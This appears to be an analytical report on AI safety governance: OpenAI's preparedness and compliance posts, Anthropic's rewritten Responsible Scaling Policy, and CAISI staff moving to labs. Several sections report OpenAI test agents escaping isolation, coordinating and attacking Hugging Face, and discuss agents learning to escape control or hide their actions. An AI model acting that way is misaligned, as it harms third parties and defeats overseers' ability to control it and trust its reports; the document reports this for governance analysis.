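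The pattern is worrying even without the coincidence. OpenAI closed three central teams in under two years and gave at least some of their work to other departments. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, resigned and said safety had taken second place to "shiny products." Obsolete also cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. That broken promise is a more serious criticism than the closure, since a team without computing power can do little research even if it stays open.

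There is a reasonable case for spreading safety work across departments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explains that a separate team may see a model only after its developers have made most of the important choices, while safety researchers who work alongside the developers can find problems earlier. But these researchers may also find it harder to object when their own department wants to launch a model.

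OpenAI made the first of these arguments in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, left during a reorganization. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Chen told staff in a memo that the company was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Chen said the change would give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models and launches.

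### What became of the preparedness team

That summer, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Weeks later, at the end of July, OpenAI reorganized, and the Financial Times described the change as the end of the preparedness team. OpenAI rejected that description. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that the company called the change "streamlining."

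The two accounts differ less than they seem to. As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin worries that no single team sees all the risks together. The leaders for each area all report to Jain, so one executive can still compare the risks, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

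Scandinaro remained at OpenAI but no longer appears to lead preparedness as a whole. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that he would concentrate on AI that can improve itself. In its denial, OpenAI listed self-improvement among the areas with their own research leaders, which fits the report, but did not name him. If the report is right, he led the team for about six months, and none of its three heads held the job for a full year.

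Observers disagreed about the wider departures, which also included OpenAI's head of ethics and its chief futurist. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called them a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. According to ETV Bharat, some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. Each view could be right about different departures. Turnover in the preparedness post began well before that summer.

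The preparedness work had its largest visible effect in August, after the reported breakup. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and kept its largest planned such run on hold. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

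These measures are better evidence than the salary, because delays and computing power are expensive for a company racing its rivals. Glaese said that researchers could not continue their work until the work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An executive in charge of both research and safety was holding up research, which counts against the fear that combining the two must weaken safety. However, OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, and even a careless developer might slow down after that. Scandinaro's contribution is also unclear, since Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the pauses in public.

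Astra also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and in April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objected that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still rewriting the rules in mid-August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level. It officially designated Astra as Critical on September 1, in the same document that described the safeguards it would require. Its announcements describe pauses in particular work but no complete halt.

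David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

### Scott Schools and the compliance post

Schools had a much longer record in his field than Scandinaro had in AI safety. According to a biography from PLI, which trains lawyers, he spent 21 years at the Justice Department, including six and a half in the office of the deputy attorney general, where he advised the department's leaders on ethics and professional responsibility. He also served as US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, in South Carolina and Northern California. In 2018 he joined Uber, where he became chief ethics and compliance officer.

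Sources give different dates for his most senior government job, associate deputy attorney general. NAFUSA's *Scott Schools Named Chief Compliance Officer for OpenAI* (2024), from an association of former US attorneys, gives January 2008 to February 2013. *Scott Schools*, a copy of his Wikipedia article, gives 2016 to July 2018. Both may be correct, since five years in the first period and a year and a half in the second would roughly match the total in the PLI biography.

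OpenAI (2024) announced Schools's appointment on October 22 and said he would work with teams across the company and with its board. It said little about what he could approve or forbid. Radical Compliance's *Compliance Jobs Report* (2024) called the announcement "flawlessly anodyne." Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Former Uber Executive as Chief Compliance Officer* (2024) reported that he was the company's first compliance chief and would help it adapt to new AI regulation around the world. He had relevant experience from Uber, which had sometimes clashed with lawmakers.

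Schools was probably still OpenAI's chief compliance officer in 2026, though this is unconfirmed. A March 2026 copy of his Wikipedia article lists him in the post. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, mentions the office but does not name who holds it. There is no sign that he has left, and ETV Bharat does not include him among the executives who departed that summer.

### Why the two jobs need different skills

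A compliance officer usually starts from an existing rule, finds out what it requires, trains staff to follow it, keeps records and investigates possible violations. A head of preparedness often has to start before a rule exists, by imagining how a new model could cause a disaster and designing a test for it. A lawyer could check whether staff ran every test they had promised, but would need technical help to judge whether a clever attacker could get more out of the model than the testers did.

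OpenAI's frameworks even define serious risk differently. The Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would exceed that threshold but fall far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage specified in the Preparedness Framework. The compliance officer would have legal duties to consider, while the head of preparedness might see the same attack mainly as a warning of something worse.

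On paper, the two share one power, which is to propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI also uses legal and compliance reviews to check that the people managing risk follow it. These reviews could fix a weakness that a former employee described to Obsolete. Even from inside OpenAI, the former employee said, it was hard to tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had done it and who was responsible. Finding that out takes patience and good records more than knowledge of biology or hacking.

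Schools's experience advising attorneys general on ethics could also help, because that work sometimes means telling powerful people that they should not do what they want. A head of preparedness must be able to do the same when a test result could delay a launch.

After the attack on Hugging Face, technical staff had to find out how the models escaped and whether they could do it again, while lawyers had to decide whom OpenAI was obliged to tell. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging unfair and unlawful business practices over the attack and OpenAI's handling of similar incidents. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the company responded that it had published technical reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

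## Holden Karnofsky and the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Unlike OpenAI's heads of preparedness, who worked under rules that other people controlled, Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the company's rules. Thirteen months later, Anthropic published a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that dropped its best-known promise, to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky says he led the rewrite. The documents from before and after it are public, so readers can compare them.

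### From grantmaking to if-then commitments

Karnofsky co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), it is one of the largest funders in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose concerns include the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, during which time Anthropic's founders left the company.

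In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies. He also wrote a report in favor of "if-then commitments," in which a company promises that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would need reliable ways to block such requests. People can agree on these commitments even if they disagree about how soon such a model will arrive.

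As quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the report also said companies could include an "escape clause" allowing them to stop complying if a rival that ignored the commitments was close to building more capable models.

In February 2025, after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile, Mathews and Goldman reported that Anthropic had hired him. The company did not announce the hire. His title was "member of technical staff," and he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and was once a roommate of her brother Dario, the chief executive.

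Anthropic did not publicize Karnofsky's appointment, so it probably did not hire him for his reputation. But the silence also spared the company some awkward questions about why its president's husband was working on rules that could delay its products.

### What the rewrite changed

Before the rewrite, Anthropic used a version of the policy that took effect in May 2025. It set capability thresholds and matched them to levels of protection called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 required strong defenses against misuse and against theft by most attackers not working for a government. ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined in detail, would add protection against theft by states. If the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as if it were above.

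The new version took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic must have ASL-3 protections | Anthropic will keep ASL-3 protections or better |
| Model gives substantial help to expert weapons teams | Anthropic expects to need ASL-4 | Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to more uses; stronger security is a recommendation for the industry |
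| Model greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic needs at least ASL-4 security | Anthropic promises security research, monitoring and tests; stronger security is a recommendation for the industry |
| Required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic finds a stopgap that protects equally well, or else withdraws the model, deletes it or pauses training | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
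| Regular public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Roadmap of safety goals |

The old policy was already conditional. A footnote said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, but would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, and now begins with weaker ones that it strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

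The two remaining duties to delay both involve models that could dramatically speed up research. One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The other applies if every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Neither duty therefore applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic.

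This could easily happen, since Dario Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

In return, the public gets more information. A Risk Report must cover the more dangerous models that Anthropic uses only internally, and explain why the benefits of proceeding justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals would create much of the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and has had important details removed from its public version by Anthropic.

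### Karnofsky's part and his reasons

Karnofsky published his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day the new policy took effect. In it, he takes "significant responsibility" for the change and says he first pushed for it in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. GovAI also says he led the work, but he could not have made the change alone because the board has to approve amendments.

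Karnofsky's main argument is that a safety target works best when it is difficult but achievable. The old RSP required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) when users sought help with chemical or biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believes they would not have managed it without a public goal.

Karnofsky thought ASL-4 had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no way to stop state-backed thieves by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. He cites RAND, a research organization that says its Security Level 5 is not currently possible. But the new policy mostly recommends Level 4 for the industry, so RAND's statement does not show that the recommendations can't be met.

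Karnofsky also thought the threat of a pause was making Anthropic's risk assessments less honest. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company could suffer badly, so they felt "enormous" pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think they made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Such pressure can matter because the evidence is often unclear. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping with weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that a company pausing as soon as it became worried would probably look alarmist, and its rivals would carry on.

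### Safety judgment or commercial pressure?

Karnofsky's earlier writing supports the view that he was adapting a promise that one company could not keep on its own. He had recommended escape clauses before Anthropic employed him, and he says he never expected such policies to produce a long voluntary pause. Some outsiders had not expected one either. Before the rewrite, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

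Many people had understood the promise as binding. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Another says people chose careers partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specific examples. In his post, he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

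The timing supports the critics' case. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic said its latest model could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic did publish a report on that model's sabotage risk, and its new Risk Reports may cover much of the same material.

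Anthropic had already loosened the policy after Karnofsky arrived and before the rewrite. In May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated employees. Karnofsky's part in that decision is unclear, but he later wrote that stopping such theft would have been unrealistic in the time available.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion was astonished that people debated the policy at length without mentioning that Karnofsky stood to become a billionaire by marriage when Anthropic went public. That financial interest is a good reason to rely on those of his arguments that outsiders can check, though it does not make any of them wrong.

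Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic rewrote the policy for commercial reasons. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests and was showing that it was "open for business." She had also objected to the old policy, because she thinks Anthropic focuses too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as fraud and chatbot errors.

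In its published case for the rewrite, Anthropic responds to both complaints, though it does not mention her. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that the RSP deals only with catastrophic risks, and that a separate usage policy and other research cover the rest.

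Dario Amodei gave a broader defense in October 2026, after the critic Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Amodei listed decisions that had been expensive for the company, such as filtering biology requests very strictly and delaying a model called Mythos. Thezvi agreed that they were expensive but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

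The two readings are hard to separate because Anthropic's argument combines them. If the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, almost anything that keeps it there, including a faster launch, can count as a safety measure. The argument may still be right. GovAI's analysts disliked the rewrite at first but came to think that admitting the limits of a promise was better than leaving in place one the company would not honor. They also argued that Anthropic's own logic implies it should push harder for regulation.

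### What Anthropic did under the new policy

The new documents have some substance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models and explains how its conclusions could be wrong, for example if models are better at acting covertly than the company believes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal due in January 2027. The goal was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks and show that it was at least as good as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty combined. This fits Karnofsky's theory about achievable targets, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

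Other changes gave the company more discretion. The February policy gave staff with regular clearance the full Risk Reports, so many employees could object if the public version was misleading. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the full version to only 200 employees, while the rest see one with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

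In July Anthropic also refined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company's models would cross it either by doubling the rate of progress or by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI does much of the research but the total gain stays ninefold because other sources of progress have slowed, the rate has not doubled.

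On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Mathur reports that the company moved the start of its main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

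Either way, Anthropic slowed down though no rule forced it to, which counts against the idea that the rewrite left only commercial motives. In February, Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like this would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, though whether it is significant is debatable. He also proposed laws that would let regulators block dangerous training and releases, which partly meets what GovAI had asked for. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, whereas the old promise gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

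### Do funders, officials and Anthropic form one network?

Some critics see Karnofsky's move as part of a larger pattern in which the same donors fund AI policy research, supply government with staff and invest in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces several of these links, partly through government records.

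Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and was nearly its only funder. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought Ben Buchanan from the center to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university. Around the same time, Moskovitz became a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

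Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Republican senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that such staff could be serving their organizations' funders instead of the public. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

The records support the links but not the claim that anyone gave Buchanan instructions. Anthropic was only months old when Matheny entered the White House, and in its 2025 letter the company defended an existing policy rather than asking officials to create one. The Washington Examiner itself points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such support can still give a rich donor's views more weight in government, even if nobody acts improperly. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic,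 by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

People in the network also disagree with one another. Some of the harshest criticism of the new RSP appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people share Karnofsky's concerns about AI.

But close ties make independent scrutiny harder to arrange, as Karnofsky acknowledges. Many Anthropic employees share social circles with the people qualified to review the company's Risk Reports and could become major donors to the nonprofits that would do the reviewing. According to thezvi, METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, has since questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk reporting while agreeing that the risk is low. METR's criticism shows some independence, but a finding of low risk would reassure outsiders more if it came from a group that had no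 part in designing the system.

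## Elizabeth Kelly, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns: the US testing institute and the companies it tests

The US government also has a small group of testers at CAISI, and people have moved between that agency and the companies whose models it tests. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, now works for Anthropic. Paul Christiano, once its head of AI safety, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and kept a government post. Collin Burns left Anthropic to run the agency but lost the job after four days.

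### What CAISI does

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. In 2026 its name changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, its scientists examine models that companies have not yet released. Among other things, they study whether hostile actors could use a model to help develop chemical or biological weapons.

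Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, Insurance Journal reported. It now also works with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this voluntary system with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI's agreements give it access to models but no power to block their release, so its influence depends heavily on who hears about its findings.

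In July 2026, for instance, CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyberattack tools, according to a letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). The agencies published the result, so businesses could consider it before using the model.

CAISI does this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness a base salary of $555,000, and CAISI's entire budget would cover 18 salaries of that size. The agency can't compete with the companies on salary, so it has to attract people who want to work for the government for other reasons.

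### Elizabeth Kelly and Beneficial Deployments

Kelly came to the institute from economic policy. She worked on the Biden administration's domestic AI policy at the White House National Economic Council, and Concordia's short biography *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her as a driving force behind it. Earlier, she ran operations at United Income, a financial start-up, and became senior vice president of growth at Capital One Investing, which bought the start-up.

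Kelly left the institute in February 2025, a year after her appointment and weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his plans for the institute were unclear. Kelly wrote that she was confident its future was "bright."

Kelly is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic. Concordia describes her work broadly, as ensuring that AI benefits all humanity. As her title indicates, her specific job is to spread useful applications of Anthropic's models. The Responsible Scaling Officer, not Kelly, handles the approval of risky models.

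Her old job as head of the AI Safety Institute therefore has less in common with her new one than headlines might suggest. Her years in a growing start-up may be at least as relevant to the new job as her time overseeing model tests. Her hiring is weak evidence about how Anthropic treats risk, because a company that cared little about safety could also want someone who understands government and can find good uses for its product.

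Another worry is that officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it. Kelly oversaw an agreement with Anthropic and later joined the company. There is little public evidence that she favored it. OpenAI reached the same kind of agreement, and the change of administration gave her an obvious reason to leave. But outsiders did not see the negotiations, and a waiting period between the two jobs would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

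### Paul Christiano's new seat and his old one

Christiano has a much more technical background. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where he launched the testing project that became METR.

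NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his official staff page, lists Christiano as head of AI safety, a post in which he would design and conduct tests of frontier models. He was never the institute's director. Kelly held that post at the time and oversaw the agreements with the companies. Some reports of Christiano's appointment at OpenAI overstated his government role. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) described him as having headed the agency that tests AI models.

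Christiano had ties to both companies that signed agreements with the institute. According to Financial News, he once lived with Dario Amodei, and he left Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the institute in 2024. METR, which grew out of his project, published the first independent findings on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident a month before he joined OpenAI's board. Few people are qualified to oversee these companies, and many of them know one another.

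Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on September 9, 2026. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but the Foundation says he is recused there from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations." This also keeps him away from tests of rivals' models, which is sensible because an OpenAI director who tested an unreleased Anthropic model could learn a competitor's secrets.

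The recusal still leaves some problems. It covers Christiano's work for the government, but the announcement contains no matching rule for the SSC, which might someday discuss CAISI's tests of an OpenAI model. He also still knows what he learned about other companies before September. And CAISI loses a lot of his help, because its main business is evaluating models. It can still ask him about standards or research methods, but not about the work it originally hired him to do.

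Christiano is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company because of the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least one director besides the SSC's chair served only on the nonprofit's board, so that the nonprofit would have directors who owed nothing to the company. But as a full member of the Foundation's board, Christiano can vote on who sits on the company's board, since the Foundation appoints those directors and can remove them.

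Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline to comply. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, complained in a September review written before the appointment that OpenAI had still not named such a director. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each sat on both boards and ran a company that was a prominent OpenAI customer.

OpenAI needed another nonprofit-only director to meet the attorney general's terms, but it could have met them with plenty of less demanding candidates than Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on loss of control. If he resigned in protest, the damage to OpenAI's reputation could be severe, so a company that planned to ignore the committee would have had reason to choose somebody else. His appointment is therefore a stronger signal than Kelly's at Anthropic. It would be stronger still if OpenAI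 hadn't badly needed credibility after its models attacked Hugging Face.

Some safety researchers disliked the move for a different reason. They feared that a board seat would make Christiano less willing to criticize OpenAI in public, and that his reputation would reassure people more than the company's conduct justified.

### What Christiano said on joining

Christiano anticipated part of that objection in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He warned that the industry was not on track, but he joined because he believed that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it "rises to the occasion."

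Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the annual risk to grow. If it stayed at 4%, the three-year risk would be about 12%, so reaching 15% requires the second and third years to average nearly 6%. He offered the numbers as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model, and warned against reading much precision into them.

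His argument has two parts. The first is that AI may soon do AI research by itself. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. AI systems would then build better AI researchers, which would build still better ones. If that loop is strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power and diminishing returns, he wrote, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

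The second part concerns how companies train AI agents. They reward an agent for getting results, and it learns to get as much reward as it can. An agent trained this way might learn to escape human control, or to hide what it has done, because this helps it score well. Christiano long considered this danger theoretical, but wrote that recent incidents suggest it is more than that. Very fast progress would make the problem harder and leave less time to solve it.

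Both parts are open to dispute. He called the evidence on the feedback loop very uncertain, and an agent that cheats on a test is still far from being able to take control permanently. But even if his estimate is three times too high, the risk over three years is 5%, which would be alarming in most industries.

Christiano also asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and its rivals by "externally verifiable behavior and results." By the same standard, his own appointment should be judged by what the committee does rather than by his reputation.

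### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The SSC can halt a release or require OpenAI to add safeguards to a model. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI's for-profit company must sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. On those questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the agreement.

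The chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. He told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns extend well beyond existential risks to "the entire swath of safety and security issues." Fortune gives the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

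On paper, the committee has far more power than OpenAI's head of preparedness, who can't stop a release. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. It is unclear whether the term covers a contract with the Pentagon or the decision to resume a risky training run. The contract between the company and the nonprofit may define it, but OpenAI has not published the relevant wording.

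The committee also has few visible resources. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. If OpenAI gave a member a 200-page safety report on Monday and wanted to release the model on Friday, the member could ask for a delay, but without staff would struggle to rerun a test or discover what the report left out. Someone with Christiano's background would at least know which questions to ask.

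### Paul Nakasone and the committee's earlier form

OpenAI had already recruited one former senior official to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Paul Nakasone, an Army general, led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations online. He retired in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* reported that joining the committee was his "first priority."

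OpenAI (2024) called Nakasone's appointment a sign of its commitment to safety and security and stressed his knowledge of cybersecurity. He knew how foreign governments steal secrets, which is useful to a company that must protect its models from spies. Christiano specializes in the danger that a model will behave in ways nobody intended. A committee needs both kinds of knowledge, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how they overlap, because misbehaving models carried it out.

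Nakasone and Christiano took the same seat at very different moments. When Nakasone joined, the committee could only advise the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, so an outsider in June 2024 had little reason to treat the appointment as a check on the chief executive. According to The Decoder, the committee then spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's processes and recommended changes that led to the stronger committee under Kolter that September. Nakasone stayed on. He may have helped give the committee some of the power that Christiano now shares, though his own contribution to the recommendations is not public.

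Nakasone had also left government before he joined OpenAI, so he had no official duties from which to recuse himself. Christiano works for the government and a company at the same time. Nakasone's appointment did raise concerns about what a former intelligence chief might bring to a technology company, including contacts that could help it sell to the government.

### How the committee has used its power

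The clearest evidence that the SSC can slow a release comes from Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information had held up a model. He reported no resistance from the company. That could mean OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for a large sacrifice. Outsiders cannot tell, because they do not know which models it delayed or for how long.

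The attack on Hugging Face exposed a limit on any power over releases, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events behind the attack. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them later took part in the attack. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed a server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

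The SSC's remit includes development, so it could have asked for safeguards earlier if it had known about the problem. A committee that reviewed only finished models would have acted too late. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation, which is a proper task for it but does not show what it knew in June.

After the restructuring, 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, drew a similar distinction between having power and using it. *OpenAI*, its interview with Tyler Whitmer, summarizes his argument as saying that the committee has "real teeth" but may lack the will to use them.

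In September, after Christiano had joined, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Christiano asked people to look for this kind of externally visible result. But Jain spoke for the company, and it is not known whether the SSC had any part in the decision.

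The following month, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote an open letter to its board members and several internal bodies, including the SSC. They wanted the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns, and agreed that monitoring mattered. The SSC would be a natural body to examine the dispute, because the managers who answered the letter had also made the decision it criticized.

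OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the current process more fully. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees, and another before outside customers get it. The SSC "may" oversee these decisions. This would let the committee act before release, which the Hugging Face incident showed was needed, but the word "may" leaves it unclear how often the committee does so. OpenAI has become more cautious since the summer, but no public decision can yet be traced to the SSC or to Christiano.

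### Collin Burns and the gap at CAISI

The government had trouble keeping a leader at CAISI, its testing agency, while a government tester was joining OpenAI's committee. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote in August that Burns was ousted four days into the job.

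According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* found that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized his last employer was Anthropic. The company was in a legal battle with the administration because it had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

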